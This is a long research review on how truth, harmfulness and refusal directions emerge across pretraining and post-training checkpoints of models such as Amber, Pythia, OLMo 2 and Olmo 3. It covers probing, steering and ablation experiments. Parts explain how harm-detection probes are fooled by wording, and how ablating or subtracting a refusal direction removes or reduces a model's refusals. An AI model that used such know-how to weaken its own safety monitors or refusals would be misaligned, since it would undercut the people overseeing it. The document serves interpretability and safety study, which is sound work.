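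A probe can do well on TruthfulQA without finding a general truth direction. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on a Llama 2 chat model's activations for TruthfulQA. The probe was 82.3% accurate on other TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54.4% across eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether the answers were correct gave 63.3%, so the probe missed relevant information that the model could use. When Liu and colleagues trained on a wide range of tasks instead, accuracy on new kinds of task rose to about 70%. The early plateau in Amber may show when a feature specific to TruthfulQA answers forms, rather than when a general truth direction does.

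The five curves are similar even though the probes detect very different properties. The robustness data, for example, consisted of film reviews with and without random changes of letter case, and detecting those changes has nothing to do with truth. The similarity also suggests that the probes may mostly measure how quickly the model develops useful representations of text.

### Two phases in mutual information

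Qian and colleagues also tracked mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They compared a given layer's activations with the labels and with the first layer's activations, which stood in for the input. Mutual information is hard to calculate for vectors with thousands of coordinates, so they used a substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. It is high when examples with similar values of one quantity also have similar values of the other.

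They report a short "fitting" phase, in which the layer's dependence on both the input and the labels increased, followed by a much longer "compression" phase, in which its dependence on the input fell while its dependence on the labels kept rising. They take this to mean that the model first learns to represent text, then discards details while keeping what matters for properties such as truth. Researchers had already described a similar sequence in much smaller networks.

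The first phase, an initial rise in dependence on the input, ended too early to appear in Amber's 360 public checkpoints, where dependence seemed only to fall. Qian and colleagues saw the rise after they retrained the model from random weights on the data for the first checkpoint and saved it more often.

However, these phases don't show when the truth direction formed. They appeared for all five properties, and they describe activations as a whole, not any particular direction. The dependence on truthfulness labels kept rising after probe accuracy had stopped improving, so the two measures give different times for when the model finished learning the distinction. The substitute measure also depends on distances between activations, which can change simply because activations grow larger during training.

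### Directions from halfway through pretraining

The same study provides some evidence that truth directions causally affect a model's answers. Qian and colleagues took the difference in mean activations between truthful and untruthful answers at a checkpoint halfway through Amber's pretraining. They added it to the activations of AmberChat, the fine-tuned version of the finished model, at every step while it generated answers to TruthfulQA questions. They did the same for OLMo, using its 279th checkpoint and a fine-tuned version called OLMo-7B-SFT. They used two fine-tuned GPT-3 models to assess whether the answers were truthful and informative.

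| Model | Direction added | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmberChat | none | 0.393 | 0.948 |
| AmberChat | from halfway through pretraining | 0.732 | 0.934 |
| AmberChat | from AmberChat itself | 0.698 | 0.948 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | none | 0.467 | 0.980 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | from pretraining checkpoint 279 | 0.671 | 0.963 |

The direction from the halfway checkpoint worked about as well in AmberChat as AmberChat's own direction, though it had some drawbacks. For example, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 36.6% to 33.6%. Du and colleagues later found that truth directions survive post-training almost unchanged. The halfway checkpoint's result suggests that at least one useful direction was already in place much earlier.

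The steering experiments share a weakness with the probes, since the direction and the test both came from TruthfulQA. The direction could encourage a style of answer that the judges favour, such as caution about surprising claims, although the informativeness scores show that the models weren't just giving noncommittal answers. The results also don't include a comparison with random directions of the same size.

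Qian and colleagues steered the fine-tuned models, not the pretraining checkpoints. A direction from halfway through pretraining can work in the fine-tuned model even if the checkpoint's own output would hardly respond to it. They also sampled directions from other stages of pretraining and found a fairly strong correlation between a checkpoint's probe accuracy and how well its direction steered the chat model. This suggests that directions become useful for steering around when probes can read them, but it doesn't show when the model begins to use them.

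### Harder tests on Olmo 3

The newest series uses a much more careful test of truth. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built as many as a million short statements covering 37 kinds of fact, from birthplaces to political parties. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false version ends in "United States Marine Corps". The false answer is always true of someone else, so a probe can't succeed only by detecting answers that are usually wrong.

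With a million labelled examples, the probe's AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose from 0.714 at step 10,000 to 0.849 by the end of the main pretraining stage and 0.895 by the end of midtraining. It was 0.889 in the released base model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 0.823 at step 15,000 to 0.897 at the end of the main stage and 0.928 in the released model.

By the earliest of these checkpoints, the score had already completed about 55% of its rise from 0.5 to its final value in the smaller model, and about 75% in the larger one. As in Pythia, much of the truth signal appeared early, and the rest took a long time. But the series has too few checkpoints to show whether the early rise was abrupt, and it doesn't include a measure of factual knowledge at the same checkpoints.

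Midtraining also reduced the smaller model's probe error (1 − AUROC) by 30%, a surprisingly large effect given that it used less than 2% as much text as the main stage. The two stages use different data, so the composition of the text may matter as well as the amount. Comparing only the start of pretraining with the released base model would not reveal midtraining's contribution.

### Fewer labels can mean a later date

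Wu and Wei also show that the apparent date of a truth direction can depend on how many examples a researcher uses to train the probe. Across finished base models from the Qwen2.5 family, they found that probe error roughly follows

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $D$ is the number of labelled examples. $E(N)$ is the lowest error a probe can reach on a model of that size. The fraction is 1 when $D = 0$ and the probe performs at chance, and it approaches 0 as $D$ grows. For truth in Qwen2.5, the fitted values are $A = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.22$ and $B = 3{,}400$.

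For a model with half a billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.56 with 1,000 labels and 0.82 with a million. For a model with 7 billion, it gives about 0.68 and 0.90. The formula's typical error is 0.03. A researcher with only 1,000 labels might wrongly conclude that the smaller model barely represents truth, because finding that information takes more data.

Early checkpoints may behave like smaller models in this respect. If so, a probe with few labels would make a truth direction appear to form later than it did. Ravfogel and colleagues don't report how many examples they used for the Pythia probes, so a shortage of labels could partly explain the low scores in the first few thousand steps. A probe with a million labels could instead make the direction appear to form earlier than it did, because it has more opportunity to learn which answers are plausible for which kinds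 of people. Bao and colleagues' check on random weights doesn't rule this out, since it used only one topic.

When a truth direction is said to form also depends on how general it has to be. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), found that larger models represent truth more abstractly, in a way that works across topics and sentence structures. Bao and colleagues tested this by training probes on statements such as "Paris is in France" and applying them to negations such as "Paris is not in France". In Llama-2-7B, the probes did no better than chance on any of the six topics. They beat chance on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B, on five in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its chat version.

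Beating chance is a low standard, and these are different models, not checkpoints from one run. But if capability grows during training as it does across these models, a truth direction for simple affirmative statements should form well before one that also handles negation. None of the checkpoint series here tests this prediction.

### Sounding true and being true

A model can also represent truth and still label claims by how plausible they sound. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of Olmo 3 checkpoints for this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. Their prompts contained labelled examples of obviously true or false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then labelled surprising claims, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, or popular misconceptions. A model that judged claims by how true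 they sounded would do well on the examples but badly on the test claims.

Checkpoints switched back and forth between labelling what was true and what sounded true, so performance didn't improve steadily. Wen and colleagues found similar switches in other tasks where following a shallow pattern gives the wrong answer. In one arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and rose again to about 82% within 40 billion tokens.

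These swings are unlikely to be ordinary noise. Wen and colleagues averaged over four random seeds, and they scored the probabilities of fixed answers, so the results don't depend on whether the model wrote in the right format. Performance on ten standard datasets was stable over the same period. In the arithmetic tests, averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general methods compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which one the model uses.

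The switching could occur because the truth direction weakens at some checkpoints and recovers later, or because the direction remains readable while the model relies on plausibility instead. Standard probing data can't distinguish these explanations, because obviously true statements also sound true. Researchers would need to train a probe on claims whose plausibility doesn't indicate whether they are true, then apply it to the checkpoints on either side of a switch. If the probe stayed accurate while the model's answers changed, the direction would have persisted and only the model's use of it would have changed.

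## Harmfulness across pretraining checkpoints

It is harder to tell when the harmfulness direction forms than when the truth direction forms, because harmful and harmless requests usually use different words. A request for help building a weapon shares little vocabulary with a request for a pasta recipe, so a probe can tell them apart even in a model that has not learned anything about harm. Truth probes perform at about chance on an untrained model, partly because the true and false statements in the standard datasets share the same words.

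### Seven kinds of harm at 39 checkpoints

The most detailed attempt is *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report that Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026. Forum posts aren't peer reviewed, and Pace and colleagues present the report as a starting point for further work.

The analysis covers 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: 28 from the main pretraining stage, seven from the midtraining and long-context stages, and the last four, which are the base, SFT, DPO and Instruct models. The main stage runs for about 1.41 million steps. Its checkpoints are taken every 1,000 steps up to 9,000, every 10,000 up to 90,000 and every 100,000 up to 900,000, so none come from the last third of the stage.

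The checkpoints also miss the very beginning of training. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues put the model's training data at 5.9 trillion tokens, or roughly 4 million tokens per step. By the first checkpoint after random weights, at step 1,000, the model had already processed about 4 billion tokens. Pythia had begun to assign higher probability to correct word forms than to incorrect ones long before it had processed that many.

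The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset that sorts prompts by type of harm. Pace and colleagues took the seven most common types: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each type, they used 1,000 prompts to find a direction and about 150 to test it. They used a balanced mixture of all seven as "general harm". The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

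The harmfulness direction at each checkpoint is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts at layer 15. That layer was chosen because it gave the highest AUROC for general harm in the finished Instruct model. Using the same layer throughout makes the checkpoints comparable, but it favours the end of training, since another layer might have worked better early on.

### A high score from random weights

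On new prompts from the same two datasets, AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at step 0, when the weights were still random. It stayed close to 1 for the rest of training, and the curves for the seven categories were almost identical.

Even a random network gives each word its own vector, which is a more likely explanation for this result than the model recognising harm before it had learned anything. In a space with thousands of coordinates, random vectors are nearly at right angles. Suppose they are exactly at right angles and of length 1, and that the activation for a prompt is the sum of its words' vectors. The difference in means then gives each word a weight equal to the share of harmful prompts that contain it minus the share of harmless prompts that do. The numbers in this table are made up.

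| Word | Harmful prompts with the word | Harmless prompts with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| how | 60% | 15% | +0.45 |
| steal | 5% | 0% | +0.05 |
| describe | 0% | 20% | −0.20 |

If all other words are equally common in both classes, "How do I steal a bike?" scores 0.50 and "Describe a bike" scores −0.20. The direction separates them correctly, although the network has learned nothing about stealing. Most of the first score comes from "how", so the harmless question "How do I repair a bike?" scores almost as high, at 0.45. A real network mixes the words in a more complicated way, but it evidently preserves enough of this information for a probe to use.

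Pace and colleagues used the same method to compute a truth direction at layer 15 from statements about cities. Its AUROC started well below the ceiling and rose during pretraining, so the method doesn't always produce a high starting score. They think the datasets explain this contrast with harmfulness better than any difference in how the model represents the two concepts does.

The result also weakens some of the evidence from finished models. Llorente-Saguer compared his harm directions with random directions in the same trained models. A difference in means computed in an untrained model is a much harder baseline to beat, and it scores about 0.9 on BeaverTails and Alpaca.

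### What harm probes learn in finished models

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had already found that probes for harmful requests rely heavily on wording and sentence structure. They trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of several chat models, usually with one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets was consistently above 98%. But a simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases in the prompts scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. High probe accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence about what a language model represents.

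The probes did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts scored 99.5% on new prompts from those datasets, but detected only 41.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29% of those in HarmBench.

To see what the probes were using, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then asked GPT-4o to reword these cleaned requests to remove the original structure. Both the cleaned and reworded requests are harmless, so a good probe should label them harmless. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

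| Model | Original harmful requests | Cleaned requests | Cleaned and reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified most of the cleaned requests as harmful, but classified most of them as harmless once the phrasing changed. They were evidently responding mainly to the phrasing of AdvBench requests. They also responded to individual words, classifying 40% to 80% of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, as harmful.

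Probes trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca still generalised poorly after post-training. They classified 34% to 43% of AdvBench requests as harmful in chat models, compared with 33% to 47% in base models. The probes did slightly better on the chat model for Gemma, but slightly better on the base model for Llama and Qwen, so the figures only partly support Wang and colleagues' description of the chat models as marginally better on unfamiliar data.

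These accuracies probably exaggerate how much information the probes lose on new data. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy there depends on the probe's threshold. If unfamiliar phrasing lowered every score, a probe could label every harmful request harmless while still ranking them all above the harmless ones. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it measures only the ranking.

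David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured ranking and got much better results. When they held out one source of malicious prompts at a time, directions learned from the other sources reached an AUROC of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 in Qwen3.5-9B. In Gemma-4-12B the AUROC was only 0.74, but it rose to 0.93 when they followed each request with an instruction to classify it. Across their Llama and Gemma tests, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved ranking about as much as "malicious" and "benign" did. David and Fomin accept the earlier criticism and don't claim that their probes detect true harmfulness. They also cite a study by Fomin in which ranking fell by 8 to 16 points on unfamiliar datasets, although the dataset-specific features it identified did not cause the drop. Shortcuts are therefore a problem, but they may not explain every failure to generalise.

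Wang and colleagues also asked three chat models directly whether requests were safe. The models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets, which suggests that they can recognise harm even when a probe fails to. This is plausible, but the datasets were ordinary ones, in which the words alone are strong evidence of whether a request is harmful. The cleaned requests would have been a better test.

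### Removing the shortcuts one at a time

Pace and colleagues tried several ways of removing these shortcuts from their tests. They always kept the directions they had computed from BeaverTails and Alpaca and changed only the test prompts.

First, a language model rewrote the test prompts to keep their meaning but use different vocabulary, avoiding terms common in the training prompts. This lowered the AUROC at the earliest checkpoints from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. For violence and privacy, the AUROC stayed near its maximum even with random weights, so the rewriting can't have removed every shortcut. It may also have added one, because the instructions differed for harmful and harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, they suggested clinical language or obscure slang and called for the same length and punctuation as the training prompts. For harmless prompts, they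 suggested formal or technical language and gave no guidance on length or punctuation.

They also tested the directions on another set of harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct, paired with several harmless datasets that Wang and colleagues had used. AUROC was still surprisingly high at some early checkpoints, and it rose and fell during training. Overlap with the exact wording of the training prompts can't fully explain this, but two sets of harmful requests can still resemble each other in vocabulary and phrasing more than either resembles ordinary instructions.

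Finally, they used the cleaned requests, in which each harmful request from AdvBench or HarmBench had a harmless counterpart with the same structure. AUROC was near chance with random weights, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and rose almost steadily over training. When they replaced the cleaned requests with the reworded versions, the high early scores and irregular changes came back.

| Test | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUROC early in training | Later course |
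|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BeaverTails | Alpaca | about 0.9 or higher | stays near the ceiling |
| Reworded | BeaverTails, new vocabulary | Alpaca, new vocabulary | 0.6–0.8 in some categories, near the ceiling in others | sharp jumps |
| Other datasets | MaliciousInstruct | several collections | high at some checkpoints | irregular |
| Matched | AdvBench and HarmBench | same requests with harmful content replaced | near chance | almost steady rise |
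| Matched, then reworded | AdvBench and HarmBench | cleaned requests with new phrasing | high again | irregular |

The last two rows are the most convincing evidence that phrasing inflates the early scores. Both rows use the same harmful requests, and their harmless requests have much the same meaning. Changing only the phrasing of the harmless requests brought back the inflated early scores.

The near-steady rise in the matched test is the best available evidence that the harmfulness direction develops during pretraining. But the matched prompts still differ in words such as "bomb" and "bread", so the test controls for sentence structure but not vocabulary. If "bomb" is more common in BeaverTails than in Alpaca, even a random network will score prompts containing it slightly higher, which could explain why some scores with random weights were above 0.5. Later in training, the rise could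 come from the model learning which words are associated with harm, without learning what a whole request would lead to.

### Harmful words before harmful combinations

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) separates these two abilities more carefully in a study of moral language. It tested 37 checkpoints of a smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from its first 36,000 training steps (about 76 billion tokens). It applied probes to pairs of sentences that differed in only a word or two, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

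Probe accuracy on these pairs was below 60% with random weights. Probes began to succeed by step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and reached an average of about 95% by step 4,000. Minimal pairs therefore avoid most of the artefact at initialisation, but a probe can still classify them using the moral connotations of words like "betrayed".

A second set of sentences made the test harder by keeping the action the same and changing a milder word. For example, it contrasted lying to one's parents to *protect* a younger brother with lying to *humiliate* him. Probes began to succeed on this set at about step 5,000, or roughly 10 billion tokens, with a range of 4,000 to 7,000 steps across four random seeds. A classifier that only counted individual words reached 63%, so this set also contains some word cues. Reblitz-Richardson therefore doesn't rely on the later start alone to show that the model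 combines words. The stronger evidence is that probes trained on some kinds of sentence also worked on others that shared almost none of the changed words.

These are statements about conduct, not requests for help, so the dates may not apply to harmfulness. If they do, the model would recognise harmful words within the first few billion tokens and simple harmful combinations soon afterwards. In Olmo 3, whose steps contain about twice as many tokens, both would happen within the first few thousand steps. No one has run a comparable test on harmful requests whose words are individually innocent, such as a would-be stalker's request for someone's daily routine.

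### Early relations and later rotations

Pace and colleagues also measured how the seven category directions relate to one another. The cosine similarity between each category direction and the general harm direction changed sharply between step 0 and about step 1,000, then stayed nearly flat for the rest of pretraining. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to general harm, discrimination was further away, and privacy was furthest. The category directions never merged into one. Fine-tuning moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm but didn't change the overall arrangement.

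Moral categories follow a similar course. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tracked six moral directions across the same 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2. The average similarity between the directions stabilized by steps 2,000 to 5,000. The directions then slowly became less similar while probe accuracy continued to rise.

However, an early arrangement doesn't necessarily show that the model understands harm. In Olmo 3, much of the arrangement was already visible with random weights, when it could reflect only the wording of the prompts. The shared Alpaca baseline also makes the directions more alike. The controls for wording and structure applied only to the AUROC tests, not to these similarities. Computing directions from matched pairs at each checkpoint would show whether the relations between kinds of harm settle this early.

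The directions continued to rotate even after their relations to one another had settled. Pace and colleagues compared the general harm direction across all pairs of checkpoints and found three blocks of high similarity: early and middle pretraining; late pretraining and the base model; and the SFT, DPO and Instruct models. Similarity fell gradually within a block and much faster between blocks. Pace and colleagues point out that the boundaries between blocks fall within stretches of evenly spaced checkpoints, which suggests that they are not just an effect of uneven spacing.

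The largest shift was from the base model to SFT, and it appeared in every category. Part of it may reflect refusal, which the same contrast also captures in a chat model. The number of training steps between the two models is unknown. If the SFT model belongs to the Instruct branch, the shift could combine two stages of training, because the gap would include the earlier fine-tuning of the Think version.

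### Changes shared with harmless prompts

Pace and colleagues tracked how far the average activation for each class moved between checkpoints. The harmful categories and the harmless prompts moved most at the same points in training. Their clusters also tightened at the same time, with the variance within each class falling by several orders of magnitude. Much of the movement was therefore not specific to harm, which suggests that training was reorganising the model's whole representation space.

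The harm direction is a difference in means, so any shift common to both classes cancels out. Shared movement alone therefore can't show that the direction changed only because of a general reorganisation. Researchers could test this by tracking an unrelated direction, such as one that separates cooking from sport, over the same checkpoints. If that direction formed the same three blocks, the rotations would probably have little to do with harm.

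Pace and colleagues suggest that tighter clusters could also raise AUROC without any new understanding of harm. For two classes whose scores follow normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$ and a gap $d$ between their averages,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If the gap equals the spread, AUROC is 0.76. Halving the spread alone raises it to 0.92, but halving both leaves it at 0.76. Tightening therefore helps only if the spread falls faster than the gap. The harm directions also became shorter early in training, so some of the tightening may simply have been a change of scale.

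A control with random labels shows that a well-organised space can produce misleading results. Pace and colleagues shuffled the "safe" and "unsafe" labels 20 times, computed the general harm direction each time, and tested it against the true labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, but individual runs varied widely at late checkpoints. If one shuffled group happens to contain slightly more harmful prompts, the resulting direction includes a small component of the real difference. When the harmful and safe clusters are tight and far apart, even a small component can separate them well or in the wrong order.

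### Directions that carry over to later checkpoints

Pace and colleagues tested whether a direction that classifies prompts at one checkpoint also works at others, by applying directions from several points in training to all the other checkpoints. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but did much worse after post-training. Those from about step 80,000 onward worked in later pretraining and in the post-trained models. Directions from the post-trained models also began to work on pretraining checkpoints at around the same step.

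The chat model's harm direction therefore seems to be recognisable long before post-training, which agrees with the comparisons of finished base and chat models. Pace and colleagues place this change in the middle of pretraining, but step 80,000 is less than 6% of the way through the main stage. The step looks later in their list of checkpoints because 19 of the 28 main-stage checkpoints come before step 100,000.

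This test used the original BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts, so the stable direction may reflect sensitivity to phrasing. Even the direction from random weights, which worked poorly at other early checkpoints, reached a high AUROC at later ones. Pace and colleagues attribute this to wording, though the random-label control suggests that luck may also have contributed.

### Steering the finished model

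The last experiment tested whether the directions could control behaviour. Pace and colleagues took general harm directions from six checkpoints and added or subtracted them at layer 15 of the finished Instruct model, at several strengths. The test prompts were a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions, and another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, an answer or incoherent. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of the questions.

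| Source of direction | Effect on the Instruct model |
|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoints | Incoherent replies; no reliable control of refusal even after rescaling |
| About step 100,000 onward | Modest, predictable changes in refusal at low strengths |
| Post-trained models | Large increases in refusal even at low strengths |

The rescaling matters because the earliest directions were very long, and adding any very long vector can break a model. The earliest directions still failed at a suitable length, so their orientation must have been wrong for the finished model. The test did not include random directions for comparison, but a direction from an untrained network is a reasonable substitute.

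Steering towards harmfulness could make the model refuse nearly everything, while steering away from it reduced refusal only modestly. Pace and colleagues infer that harmfulness is one of several inputs to refusal. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Because of that separation, changes in refusal only indirectly measure changes in perceived harm. Some of the asymmetry arises because the refusal rate started at 31%, so it could rise by 69 points but fall by only 31.

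Reblitz-Richardson reports that the main pretraining stage ends at step 1,413,814, so step 100,000 is about 7% of the way through. By then the model had processed roughly 420 billion tokens. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that this model's preference for correct word forms levelled off between 10 and 100 billion tokens, and that its word vectors became stable only near 2 trillion. So by step 100,000 the model had learned basic grammar and had a direction that can influence the finished model's refusals, but its representation of word meaning did not settle until much later.

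Like the steering of AmberChat, this test shows when the direction becomes compatible with the finished model, not when it starts to affect the checkpoint it came from. An earlier checkpoint might use a harm direction that later training rotated, and steering the Instruct model would not reveal it. Researchers could instead steer each checkpoint with its own direction and see whether this changes how the checkpoint completes a sentence about the dangers of a request.

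The steering test also can't show whether the change was gradual or abrupt. Pace and colleagues don't say which six checkpoints they used for it. When comparing categories, they represented training with six checkpoints, which were steps 0, 100,000 and 900,000 of the main stage, one checkpoint each from midtraining and long-context training, and the Instruct model. If they steered with the same six, they tested nothing between random weights and step 100,000. The directions could have become effective slowly over that period or suddenly at any point within it. The study already includes 18 checkpoints from that gap, so repeating the steering test with directions from those checkpoints would considerably narrow down when the directions became effective.

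## Refusal across post-training checkpoints

In Olmo 3, the harmful–harmless direction shifts most between the base model and SFT, which is also when models usually start to refuse reliably. To find out when the refusal direction forms, researchers need to test whether a direction controls refusal at each stage of post-training. Two studies from 2026 come closest to doing this. One compares the released stages of a single model, and the other tracks a small set of neurons through a safety fine-tuning run.

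### Five versions of OLMo 2

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets compared five public versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2: the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model, an intermediate model from reinforcement learning, and the final Instruct model. For each version and layer, Labunets used 60 harmful prompts from AdvBench and a set of harmless ones to compute a difference-in-means direction just before the model writes its first word. Labunets then ablated that direction to measure how many refusals depended on it.

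| Version | Refusal of harmful prompts | Effect of ablating its own direction | Direction similar to the final one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | little | negligible | no |
| SFT | nearly all | clear, but smaller than later | yes |
| DPO | nearly all | large | yes |
| Intermediate RL | nearly all | large | yes |
| Instruct | nearly all | large | (reference) |

A working refusal direction exists by the end of SFT, and later training barely changes it. Labunets acknowledges that this comparison is descriptive, because the stages differ in data, objective and number of updates. Labunets also tested each direction on the prompts used to find it, so the measured effects are probably larger than they would be on new prompts.

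The ablation result does not rule out that the OLMo 2 base model may have had a means of refusing that it did not use. Ablation can only remove refusals that a model would otherwise produce, so it will have almost no effect on a base model that hardly refuses, even if adding the direction could cause refusals. Labunets does not report a test of adding the direction, but Kissane and colleagues induced refusals in other base models by adding one.

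A base model that fails to refuse may still recognise harm. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) used activations from the larger, 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to detect harmful content. It measured detection with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts a detector catches with the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful. The average F1 was 50 after 1 billion tokens of pretraining, 72 after 42 billion and 80 in the finished base model. It was 90 in the Instruct model, so post-training improved detection further.

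### The same direction with a larger effect

The SFT model and later checkpoints refuse nearly all the harmful prompts, and their refusal directions are almost parallel. But ablating this direction removes fewer refusals from the SFT model, so later training must have made refusal depend more on a direction that already existed.

Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, but their SFT and Instruct models came from separate branches. In OLMo 2, the later versions descend from the SFT model, so differences in fine-tuning data are less likely to explain the pattern.

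Du and colleagues suggest that preference training weakens an SFT model's strong tendency to refuse. This could apply here, because a model whose tendency to refuse is stronger than necessary could lose one source of refusal and still refuse. Olmo 3's behaviour fits this idea. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often 12 of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints gave unsafe answers to two collections of harmful requests.

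| Version of Olmo 3 | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both branches, and the Instruct model was safest straight after SFT. But these rates come from a different model, and they don't measure how close each refusal was to becoming an answer. The AdvBench results can't measure this either, because every post-trained version of OLMo 2 refuses nearly all of those prompts. Measuring the probability of a refusal at each stage, before and after ablation, would better test whether the SFT model's refusals are just further from becoming answers to begin with.

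### How one opening word could create a direction

Labunets also suggests where the refusal direction comes from. During SFT, a model sees harmful requests on many subjects, but the refusals it is trained to imitate often start the same way, for example with "I'm sorry". Labunets cites Qi and colleagues, who found that safety fine-tuning makes its largest updates at the first few tokens of the reply. If those tokens are the same for requests about weapons and fraud, training may push the activations for both in the same direction.

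The argument starts at the last layer, where each word $k$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $w_k$. The model gives word $k$ a higher probability when the activation $h$ points further along $w_k$. Suppose the refusal starts with word $r$, and the model currently gives each word $k$ a probability $p_k$. The step that most quickly reduces the loss on that first word changes the activation to

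$$h^{+} = h + \gamma\Big(w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of the step. The activation moves towards the refusal word and away from the words that the model expected to write.

In a hypothetical example, the model is certain to open its reply to harmful prompt A with "Here" and its reply to harmful prompt B with "First". We assume that all output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

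| Refusal openings | Push on A | Push on B | Cosine between pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" for both | $w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Here}}$ | $w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{First}}$ | 0.5 |
| "I" for A, "Sorry" for B | $w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Here}}$ | $w_{\text{Sorry}} - w_{\text{First}}$ | 0 |

When refusals share an opening, part of their push on the activations is identical, and this part adds up over thousands of examples while the rest varies. The model's predictions also matter. If it would have opened both replies with "Here", the cosine between the two pushes would be 1 for refusals with the same opening and 0.5 for refusals with different openings, so even refusals with different openings would push the activations partly the same way.

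### Measuring concentration

Labunets measures how concentrated a set of vectors is by its stable rank. If each row of a matrix $M$ is one vector, the stable rank is

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

The numerator is the total squared length of the rows, and the denominator is the largest part of that total that lies along any single direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and higher if they spread evenly over several directions.

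For the first words of refusals, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of training examples that start with the most common word. Each example is a row in a matrix, with a 1 in the column for its first word and zeros elsewhere. With 100 examples, the total squared length of the rows is 100. If 80 of them start with "I", the largest squared length along any one direction is 80, so the stable rank is 100/80, or 1.25.

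| First words of the refusals | Largest share | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 1 |
| 80% the same, the rest varied | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% the same, the rest varied | 50% | 2 |
| Four equally common words | 25% | 4 |

A few unusual refusals therefore make little difference, however varied they are, as long as one opening dominates.

This number describes the training text, and the activations may not follow it exactly. Labunets tested the connection by pairing 80 harmful prompts with refusals that used between one and 16 openings. More openings raised the stable rank of the pushes, but at the last layer it soon levelled off because the model's predictions stayed the same whichever refusals it was given to imitate. The stable rank was about twice as high at a middle layer as at the last, so variety in the openings affected the part of the model where the refusal direction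 works best.

### Testing the explanation

Training changes weights, so a push on an activation is only hypothetical. Labunets therefore took one very small training step on each prompt, measured how the activation moved, and restored the weights before the next prompt.

Steps towards a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards an answer or random English words moved them the opposite way. Across seven sets of prompts, the main axis of movement at the middle layer had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The movements had stable ranks of roughly 1 to 3, out of a possible 60 for 60 prompts. The activations of harmful prompts, measured from the average harmless activation, were concentrated in about as few directions.

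Labunets compared the directions of variation that remained after subtracting the averages, and these matched less well. At the last layer, they overlapped more for refusal training than for the controls. At the middle layer, the overlap depended more on the choice of prompts than on whether the target reply was a refusal.

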